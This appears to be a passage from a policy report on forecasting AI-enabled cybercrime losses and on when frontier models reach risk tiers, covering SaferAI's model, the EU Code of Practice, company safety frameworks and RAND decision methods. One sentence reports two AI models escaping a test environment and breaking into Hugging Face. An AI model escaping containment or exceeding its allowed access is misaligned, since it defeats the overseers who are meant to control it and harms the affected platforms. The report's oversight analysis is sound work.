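Suppose the baseline loss per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $20 million. The mean is $4.8 million. If a simulated expert decides that AI raises the most likely loss to $3 million, but gives a range of only $2 million to $4 million, the mean falls to $3 million. The expert has predicted worse attacks, and the model reports a smaller loss. (These figures are also invented.)

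SaferAI tested the simulated experts on the scenario that human experts had estimated. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in losses was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore seriously understate what human experts would expect. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports encouraging results from similar panels of AI models on three cybersecurity tests, but predictions of test results are easier to check than predictions of how many people will turn to crime. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

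### From test scores to a schedule for defences

The model's estimates depend on what AI can do, with no mention of when. To get losses by date, a planner combines them with a forecast of test scores:

expected loss in year t = Σ P(AI is at level k in year t) × loss at level k.

Continuing the invented example, suppose that AI at a low level leaves losses at $50 million. At a medium level, it raises the success rate to 8%, for a loss of $80 million. At a high level, it also raises attempts to 15, for a loss of $120 million. A forecaster supplies the probabilities in the table, and the remaining probability goes to the low level.

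| Year | Medium level | High level | Expected loss | Saved by preventing the rise in success | Extra saved by also preventing the rise in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 10% | $66 million | $13.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 2028 | 50% | 30% | $86 million | $28.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 2029 | 25% | 70% | $106.5 million | $39 million | $17.5 million |

If the defence against successful attacks costs $20 million a year to run, it is worth running from 2028. If the defence against extra attempts costs $10 million a year, it is worth adding from 2029. The first takes one year to build and the second takes two, so the government should begin both at the start of 2027. If a new test result changes the probabilities, the planner can keep the loss estimates, as with the conditional forecasts of epidemics.

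The schedule also depends on whether criminals can use the AI that achieves these scores. SaferAI assumes that they have unrestricted access to it, because people still regularly get around the safeguards on leading models. If there were only a 50% chance each year that criminals had such access, all the savings in the table would halve, and the first defence would no longer cover its $20 million cost even in 2029. A planner therefore has to forecast criminals' access to AI as well as what the AI can do, and better safeguards on AI models could replace some spending on other defences.

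The model's assumptions about the best available AI are already out of date. They date from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55% of the Cybench tasks and the best BountyBench result SaferAI used was 12.5%. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes newer models such as Claude Mythos as increasingly able to find and attack unknown software flaws with minimal human oversight. In the summer of 2026, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* suggested that insurers reconsider how often they expect attacks.

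New test scores can update SaferAI's estimates only until AI solves every task. After that, the model gives the same risk estimate for a system that barely solves them all and a far more capable one. SaferAI thinks the method's main limitation is probably its reliance on two tests, and is working on adding incident records and more realistic hacking exercises.

### Setting thresholds with a Bayesian network

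*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to compare SaferAI's method with the one in the Berkeley white paper that described the extortion case. Developers of both methods contributed to the paper, so it is not an independent review, but it states the weaknesses of each plainly.

SaferAI estimates what a particular attack would cost. The Berkeley team estimates the chance that AI has pushed a broader risk, such as phishing, past a threshold at which a company or regulator should respond, perhaps by pausing a release or ordering an audit. Both teams use Bayesian networks, but the Berkeley one includes defences as variables, while SaferAI holds them constant. A defender deciding what to buy would get more from SaferAI's detailed steps, and a regulator deciding whether to intervene would get more from a model that concentrates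 on the threshold.

Adding variables quickly makes the model harder to build. If a yes-or-no variable depends on n others of the same kind, someone has to supply 2ⁿ probabilities for it, which is 32 for five causes and 1,024 for ten. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show that large losses lead companies to improve their defences, which then reduces losses. Modellers can get around this by giving each period its own set of variables, but this adds even more probabilities to estimate.

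Incomplete coverage is a problem for both methods. Workshop participants thought many current models give only a lower bound on risk because they leave out so many possible attacks. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of $1 billion in extra losses a year. If the modelled attacks add up to $1.2 billion, the regulator can act without knowing about the rest. If they add up to $600 million, the regulator can't conclude that the AI is safe enough, because the omitted attacks could push the total over the threshold.

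The attacks missing from SaferAI's model may also be the worst ones. SaferAI has trouble modeling attacks that have never happened, because the experts have no past rate to adjust. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a July 2026 report on one such case, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid that would black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is around ten thousand times the disruption from any cyberattack on a grid so far. For rare disasters, a separate, deeper model may be better than adding a tenth scenario to SaferAI's nine. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published the same month, builds such a model for destructive programs that spread by themselves, like WannaCry and NotPetya.

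### Checking the model and keeping it current

Nobody has yet tested SaferAI's model against actual losses. Murray and colleagues argue that using numbers at least makes a test possible. If a model predicts that damage will increase tenfold and annual estimates hardly change, reviewers know that something is wrong. A prediction of a 40% increase would be much harder to test, because ransom payments vary widely from year to year, victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and different sources give very different totals. Losses could also stay flat because defenders improved, in which case the model might have been right about the attackers.

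Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps novice hackers with one step, much as the laboratory trial did for biology, and modellers can compare the result with the experts' estimate. They can also vary each input to see whether the conclusions change. This shows which inputs most need better evidence, but a model whose conclusions hold steady can still be wrong.

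Workshop participants disagreed about how often to update models, but generally thought that events, not just the calendar, should prompt a review. Examples include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign or evidence against one of the model's assumptions. This requires modellers to keep a list of their assumptions and the evidence for each. At SaferAI's price, having people estimate all nine scenarios again would cost about $90,000, which is little compared with annual cybercrime losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Time and people are scarcer than money, because AI can improve noticeably in eight weeks and few experts understand both AI and cybercrime well enough to take part.

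### More accurate, or only more precise?

One reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that this detail helps, and guessed that SaferAI would get better estimates by describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking how much annual damage they expect. The experts could account for factors the multiplication leaves out. For example, criminals may attack far more often once an attack becomes profitable, and governments may intervene if losses grow too large.

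SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different situation. It cited older research that supports breaking questions up. But it acknowledged that combining the narrow answers could lose any accuracy gained by splitting the question, and that it hadn't compared the two approaches.

Splitting the estimate of losses into four factors improves it only when experts know the factors much better than the total, and when they aren't too optimistic or too pessimistic about all of them at once. Suppose experts typically misjudge each one by a factor of two. If their errors are independent, some cancel and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If all the errors point the same way, it is wrong by a factor of 16. An expert who can guess the total directly to within a factor of three would do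 better in both cases.

The factors can also be correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI changes nothing and a 50% chance that it raises both attempts and success as in the first example. The expected loss is $85 million, with a 50% chance of the worst result, $120 million. A model that treats the two increases as independent gives a similar expected loss, $81 million, but only a 25% chance of the worst result. An insurer that used this model to set its reserves could be badly underprepared. SaferAI reduces the problem by tying the estimates to test scores and using one expert's answers for each simulated year, but otherwise assumes the factors are independent.

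The detailed model is more useful for comparing defences, because an error that changes every loss by the same proportion doesn't change how the defences rank. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several models, which may agree on the ranking of the options but disagree about total damage.

A small change in the estimates can still reverse a close ranking. If AI raised the success rate to 7% instead of 8%, preventing the rise in attempts would save $35 million, more than the $30 million saved by preventing the rise in the success rate. A government also can't tell from a ranking whether even the best option is worth buying, because that depends on the total losses. It would be sensible to rank defences with the detailed model, ask experts separately for the total, and investigate whenever the model's total and the experts' total are far apart.

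## Estimating when models will reach the next risk tier

Anyone scheduling defences against cybercrime needs to know when AI will reach each level of ability. Outsiders have to infer this from released models, but developers know what they are training now and plan to train next. In July 2025 the European Union published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which developers of the most advanced models agree to estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier.

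### What the Code requires

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool, so a company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies. A newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), reported 29 signatories in February 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The forecasting commitment is in the Code's safety chapter, which covers only models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. When the Code came out, the chapter's chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of these models, and worried that the threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

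Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the AI, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each, they define risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's present abilities, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must define another.

Under Measure 1.1, a company's safety framework must include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models" (as reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition; Zacherl, 2025). The estimate is of when the company will have such a model, not when it will release one. This makes it more useful, since companies often use new models internally before releasing them.

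The company may give its estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates it makes with other companies. It must justify the estimate and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the unredacted version within five business days of that confirmation. If the company leaves both steps to the last moment, the AI Office first reads the estimate about a week before release. Companies publish at most a summary, and only "as necessary".

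A company may also have to act on its estimate. Under Measure 4.2, a company that can reasonably foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable must deal with them before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the release. A company could therefore postpone these duties by estimating that it will reach a dangerous tier in three years rather than three months.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a blank form for the estimate. For each risk, the company fills in its probability of passing its current highest tier within a stated number of months, then the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and then its reasons, assumptions and main uncertainties.

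The percentiles are worth insisting on because they let the AI Office estimate the chance that a model arrives before its safeguards. Suppose a company gives 5, 12 and 30 months, and the safeguards for the next tier take nine months to build. If the probability is spread evenly between the percentiles, the chance that the model arrives first is 10% + (4/7 × 40%), or about 33%, even though the median leaves three months to spare. The company could also satisfy the Code by writing "5 to 30 months", which doesn't give the AI Office enough information for this calculation.

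### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the public summary of the framework it prepared for the EU. It defines three risk tiers for each of three areas: cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. At the highest cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The summary gives no date or date range for reaching any tier. It doesn't state which tiers OpenAI's current models have reached, so readers can't tell which tier is next.

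For manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and publishes no tiers. The Code lets companies use criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the main four. The fuller version that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may fill these gaps.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* warns that developers may build powerful AI within the next one to two years. This range covers the arrival of powerful AI as a whole rather than of each risk tier, so it can justify general urgency but can't be used to determine whether the company will need its biological safeguards before its cyber ones.

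According to Future AGI (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" to give an earlier warning than its existing critical levels. An earlier warning is useful even without a forecast, but someone still has to estimate how long models will take to get from the tracked level to the critical one.

Published frameworks were already weak before the EU could enforce any rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

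Without published dates for the tiers, outsiders can't check the accuracy of the companies' estimates. The closest available test involves Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic told investors it might soon meet this threshold, but Cotra thought at the time that it already had. If she is right, Anthropic gave the warning after meeting the threshold.

### From a forecast to a testing schedule

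A company can use its forecast to decide how often to test its models and how far below the dangerous level to set an alarm. Suppose a model's capability doubles every four months and the company sets its alarm two doublings below the dangerous level. The model then reaches the alarm level eight months before the dangerous one. If the company tests every six months, it could have only two months left when it detects the crossing, but it needs three months to install safeguards.

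If the model passes the alarm level just after a test, the company won't find out for six months. The safeguards will be ready three months after that, nine months after the model passed the alarm level and one month too late. In general, a plan works even in the worst case if

time between tests + time to install safeguards ≤ doublings of margin × doubling time.

If the model is equally likely to pass the alarm level at any point between tests, this plan will fail one time in six, because the safeguards are late only when the model passes that level in the first month after a test. A company might accept those odds for a minor risk, but not for one that could kill thousands of people.

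| Plan (all figures invented) | Warning | Longest wait for a test | Installation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 8 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month late |
| Test every four months | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month to spare |
| Set the alarm three doublings below | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months to spare |
| Prepare safeguards so that installing them takes one month | 8 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month to spare |
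| Test every four months, but capability doubles every three | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month late |
| Test every four months, but the tests miss one doubling of ability | 4 months | 4 months | 3 months | 3 months late |

Each of the three repairs has a drawback. Frequent tests take up staff time and computing power. A lower alarm threshold is reached sooner, so the company may pay for safeguards long before it needs them, or for a danger that never arrives. Preparing safeguards beforehand also costs money early, and it isn't enough if progress speeds up. If capability doubled every three months, the company would need seven months of warning but have only six.

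The last two rows show why a company needs a safety margin as well as a forecast. In the first, progress is faster than forecast. In the second, the testers don't get the model to show everything it can do, so the model reaches the alarm level one doubling before they notice. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for both problems, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the chance that people will get around the safeguards.

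OpenAI treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. In effect, this lowers the level of capability that triggers a response, though without a number it is hard to tell by how much.

Companies can also misjudge how long safeguards take. Anthropic moved one security goal in its roadmap from 15 May to 30 September 2026, a delay of four and a half months. If installation in the example were delayed by the same amount, it would take seven and a half months instead of three, and the company would have to test every two weeks.

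The Code requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also run lighter tests between updates, at trigger points they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or level of user access. A company that tested only for the updates would be following the failed plan.

Tests tied to capability adjust to the pace of progress better than tests on fixed dates. Suppose the company in the example tests after every doubling, perhaps using training compute and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when one has occurred. The longest wait between tests is then four months, and it shrinks if progress speeds up. With a doubling time of three months, the safeguards are ready just in time. With a doubling time of two months, the company has only four months of warning but may need five, up to two waiting for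 the next test and three installing the safeguards. At that pace it has to prepare the safeguards in advance or set the alarm at a lower capability level.

OpenAI's public framework is much looser. The company may run lighter tests "from time to time", when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. Neither condition limits how long a model under development can go untested.

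### How company commitments changed

A forecast of when models will reach the next tier is useful only if reaching it changes what the company does. In 2023, METR proposed policies that tie a company's actions to such tiers, and Anthropic published its first that September. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with such policies. Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did.

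Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unilateral commitment. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and an appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic also added the public roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of them.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing course. The thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. It has also argued that a pause by one developer achieves little while others continue.

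The second reason has some merit. If the leading company pauses for six months and its nearest rival is three months behind, the most advanced AI is delayed by only three months. But a pause also prevents harm from the company's own model, and rivals' progress doesn't make that model safer. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a stronger reason to define them better, and perhaps to let someone else decide when a model has crossed one, than to make the response optional.

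Critics have been harsher. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision, and that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark and people who want AI to develop faster.

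Signing the Code restores part of what Anthropic dropped. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But they write the criteria themselves, and some have added "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company advance because a competitor has already deployed something unsafe. Without limits on these clauses, two companies could each use the other's progress to justify their own. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

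Anthropic now wants governments to set rules that would bind every leading developer. It proposes that the law require published safety frameworks and risk reports at least every six months, and Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases. The US government has so far preferred self-regulation. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach.

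### Enforcement in California and Europe

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, it argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning transparency once competition intensified. Two months later, it dropped the commitment to pause. SB 53 allowed this because it requires companies to disclose their safety practices but not to commit to pausing. The commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company keeps separate from its SB 53 framework.

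| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of covered models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Estimate of when models will reach the next tier | Not required | Required of companies that sign the Code |
| Who can read the framework | The public | The AI Office in full, the public at most in summary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

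The figure for Californian fines comes from TensorFeed, a technology site. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €30 billion would be €900 million. The European compute threshold is also lower, so models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations fall under the EU rules but not under SB 53.

Californians can therefore read a company's framework but have no right to a forecast. In the EU, officials receive the forecast, but the public may never see it. It would be better to publish the estimates and withhold only the commercially sensitive reasoning. A range of months for when models will reach a broad risk tier reveals little to competitors, particularly when chief executives already give dates for AGI in interviews.

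The EU's obligations for developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the obligations began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. They could easily read every estimate produced under the Code, but testing whether the estimates are reasonable is much harder, especially if the compute threshold eventually covers hundreds of models.

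The AI Office also depends on companies to learn about incidents. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

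Britain has even fewer powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified gaps in British regulation, including the lack of legal powers to access models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

### Whether to trust a company's own forecast

Developers know more than anyone else about their next models, but they also have reasons to bias their estimates. A company that publicly predicts rapid progress may attract investors and staff, while an early date in a confidential filing can lead to expensive safeguards and difficult questions from regulators. Todd found that company leaders' public predictions had been slightly too early, but their filings to the AI Office may not err in the same direction.

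A company could also give a range so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong, such as three months to ten years to reach the next tier. Nobody could plan around that estimate or hold the company to it. The Code's requirement to give reasons and assumptions helps only if the AI Office sends such estimates back.

The company also writes the tiers. If it expects to reach one within six months, it can redefine the tier so that the estimate becomes two years, even though the model hasn't changed. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues more broadly that the AI Office is enforcing definitions over which it has little control, and that companies don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For forecasts, a simple first step would be to require companies that change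 a tier to give new estimates for both the old and new versions. They already have to explain changes to their frameworks in a changelog.

Combining estimates from several companies would reduce the effect of each company's bias. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories discussed this in March 2026 as a way to produce an overall industry view. However, an average can hide how soon the leading company expects to reach the next tier. If one company expects to reach it in 6 months and three others expect to take 18, 24 and 36, the average is 21 months, and a regulator relying on it would be 15 months late for the first company. The AI Office should therefore collect each company's estimate separately and give the most weight to the earliest.

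Scoring past estimates would give companies a reason to be accurate. Suppose ten companies each gave percentiles for when their models would reach the next tier of four risks. In about four of the 40 cases, the models should reach the tier before the 10th-percentile date. If that happened in twelve cases, the companies as a group would be overestimating how much time they had. The early percentiles are also the first that can be checked, often within a year. But a single breakthrough could carry several companies past their tiers at once, so the AI Office would need results from a few periods before drawing firm conclusions. It could also learn very little about any one company from only four estimates.

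In the meantime, the AI Office can compare a company's estimate with other information. The company's report on each model must describe the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months and how its later models may differ. A company that plans a much larger training run but expects no new tier for three years should have to explain why. If the explanation is weak, the AI Office can demand documents or run its own evaluation. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which an employee could use if the company's internal forecast had a much earlier date for the next tier than the forecast it filed.

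Outside evaluators can help establish which tier a company has reached. The Code gives them free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and companies normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access is less useful for estimating when a company will reach the next tier, because evaluators don't automatically see models still in development. The rules on who qualifies as an evaluator are also unfinished. In June, the AI Office was still seeking advice on how independent and how well qualified evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

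Someone in the company other than the forecasters should also check the forecast. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The team that owns a risk could make the estimate, and the assurance team could compare it with the company's research plans and past errors.

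Because OpenAI's tiers are public, independent forecasters such as the LEAP panel could also estimate now when a model will reach the highest cyber tier. The panel would know less than OpenAI about its next model, but would gain nothing from forecasting a late date. The panel's 10th percentile might be 6 months, for example, and the company's 18 months. The AI Office could then plan its tests around the earlier figure while it investigated the difference, because a few unnecessary tests would do far less harm than discovering a dangerous model a year late.

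## RAND's approach to acting without an agreed date

A regulator can plan around the earliest credible forecast when a false alarm means only a few extra tests. Most policies are more burdensome than that, and some do real damage if advanced AI turns out to be decades away. If credible probabilities fall on both sides of the threshold at which a policy becomes worthwhile, the cost-loss rule can't determine whether to adopt it. RAND researchers have worked on such decisions for decades, mostly in water management, flood protection and defence, and Sarma and colleagues apply some of the same thinking to AGI.

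### Testing plans instead of predicting

In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who favoured combat simulations to use them to predict the coming war. The colleagues declined, saying the models offered insight, not predictions. The researchers who later developed robust decision making thought the sceptics had asked the wrong question, because a model that couldn't predict the war might still have helped the British choose which forces to bring.

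*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, in which analysts start with a plan. They run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, find out what separates the futures in which the plan works from those in which it fails, then change the plan and run the model again. Analysts usually start instead with a best estimate of the future and look for the best response to it.

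The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, had a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency would carry out its projects. In nearly 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. High costs arose only when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

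The agency then considered checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and acting if it grew too large. This alone cut the number of high-cost cases to about 30 without changing the agency's first steps. The agency adopted the checks along with some extra recycling and storage, a plan that left 25 high-cost cases and that even customers who doubted climate change could support.

The method can also expose an unnoticed assumption that determines the answer. In 2007, Congress was considering whether to renew a law under which the government covered insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied that payment from nothing to full compensation and found that the law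 saved money under most plausible assumptions. Estimates of the cost of AI regulation can have the same weakness. A government that does nothing now may rush to impose harsh rules after a disaster, and estimates should count the cost of those rules as part of the cost of waiting.

Failing in 120 of 200 cases doesn't mean a plan has a 60% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the range of assumptions and some may be very unlikely. In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether people facing deep uncertainty should settle for a plan that does acceptably well across many futures. Anyone who follows this rule still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to count. Lempert and colleagues make that judgement easier by asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan to another.

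### Plans that change with the evidence

The water agency's five-yearly checks are a simple example of an adaptive plan. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) describes a more elaborate kind, in which planners commit to short-term actions and agree on a framework for later ones. They first work out the conditions that would make each measure inadequate, such as a one-metre rise in sea level, and then estimate when those conditions will occur. If the forecast changes, they can revise the dates and keep the rest of the analysis.

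London's flood defence plan is an example of this approach. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan protects 1.25 million people and £200 billion of property. It allows for a 90 cm rise in sea level by 2100, but planners can adapt it for a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Officials check indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

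The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* summarises the plan's first full review. Officials brought forward the deadline for adapting defences west of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a successor to the Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The earlier decision leaves enough time for planning and approval of the successor, which has to be working by 2070.

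Planners can also look for the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were wrong. For each one that could fail during the plan's lifetime, they choose a signpost (an event or trend that would show the assumption failing) and prepare a response. A ten-year retraining programme, for instance, assumes that AI won't take over most office work in the next five years. A sharp fall in the hiring of junior office staff would be a signpost.

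Adaptive plans work only when the warning comes early enough to put the response in place before the danger arrives. Planners can check sea level every five years because it rises slowly. Anthropic's figures showed that the automation of AI research can change a great deal within six months, so governments need to monitor AI far more often and prepare more of the response in advance.

### Choosing by regret

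To compare plans, analysts need a measure of robustness. A common one is regret, meaning how much more a policy costs than the best policy would have cost in the same future:

regret = cost of the chosen policy − cost of the best policy for that future.

The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities.

Suppose a government can wait, build capacity or impose strict limits on AI development now. Building capacity means hiring technical staff, testing models and preparing emergency plans. Advanced AI counts as "early" if it arrives by the end of 2030. Losses include both the harm from AI and the burden of the policy.

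| Policy (all figures invented) | Cost if early | Cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 40 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Strict limits now | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Building capacity is never the best policy in hindsight, but it has by far the smallest largest regret. It also has the lowest expected cost over a wide range of probabilities. If p is the probability of early arrival, the expected costs are

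waiting: 100p
building capacity: 5 + 35p
strict limits: 50 − 30p.

Waiting has the lowest expected loss when p is below 5/65 (about 8%), building capacity when p is between 5/65 and 45/65 (about 69%), and strict limits when p is above 45/65.

Most of the forecasts in earlier sections fall inside this range. If probability is spread evenly between published dates, the 2023 survey's figures for tasks give a 16% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and the February Metaculus figures give 44%. Ord's forecast gives about 20%, and Kokotajlo's from early 2026 gives about 50%. Although these forecasts are for different milestones, they all support the same policy. LEAP's experts are just below the range at roughly 7%, where building capacity costs only 0.45 more than waiting. The top of the AI Futures Project's November range is a 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything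 before 2028. Someone who accepts that figure would probably put the chance by 2030 above 69% and should choose strict limits.

A better forecast is therefore valuable only if it could move the government's estimate out of the range in which it would build capacity. Suppose the estimate starts at 30%, which gives building capacity an expected cost of 15.5. A study that will change the estimate to either 20% or 40% is worth nothing for this decision, because the government would build capacity either way. A study with a two-thirds chance of changing the estimate to 5% and a one-third chance of changing it to 80% is worth 3.5, because the government would wait at 5% and impose limits at 80%.

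The size of the loss can matter more than the date. If the loss from early arrival were ten times as large under every policy, building capacity would minimise expected loss only when the probability of early arrival was between about 0.8% and 18%. A government that put the probability at 30% should then impose strict limits, which minimax regret would also favour. But this depends on the limits working. If development moved abroad and the limits reduced harm no more than building capacity did, they would cost more for no extra benefit.

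### What RAND recommends for AGI

Sarma and colleagues review published forecasts and offer principles for using them. They don't calculate regrets or run a model across many futures. AI models drafted most of the prose, while the researchers directed the work and checked the facts and citations.

Sarma and colleagues mainly advise using forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They want government agencies to prepare for the early arrival of AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They would concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. This is a good way to act without agreeing on a date, but a ministry can think of more plausible disasters than it can afford to prepare for, so it still needs rough probabilities to divide its budget.

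Sarma and colleagues also regard growth in computing power, growth in investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates as robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. "Robust" here refers to how consistent and independent the evidence is. More computing power doesn't by itself establish when AI will gain a given ability, and Kaplan's disclosure that some frontier Claude models used less computing power than outsiders had assumed is a reason for extra caution about this signal.

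RAND presents arguments for and against giving early arrival extra weight. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation will still have produced trained staff and better tests. However, premature rules can block open-source development, which concentrates power in a few companies, and can cripple defensive uses of today's AI. These harms are easier to overlook than a disaster because they are diffuse and slow to appear.

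The two sides are largely talking about different policies. Arguments for early preparation mostly concern measures like building capacity, which costs 5 in the invented example if AI comes late, while arguments against it mostly concern measures like strict limits, which cost 50. A government can accept both arguments by building capacity now and asking for stronger evidence before it restricts development.

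Sarma and colleagues sort policies in much the same way. They would fund technical expertise, testing, the tracking of AI's abilities and international forums regardless of when advanced AI arrives. They consider aggressive near-term safety requirements a bet on early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to workforce policy a bet on late arrival. Governments that make such bets should say so and set a time to reconsider them.

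The evidence that should prompt action also differs by field:

- **Security:** Governments should respond to what a model can do in tests, before its release, and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also need to ask whether a new ability really changes the balance between attackers and defenders.
- **Innovation:** Support for research, training and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts, because starting and stopping it is costly.
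- **Labour:** Governments can wait for job losses or falling wages before paying out more support, but they have to build the system that pays it beforehand.

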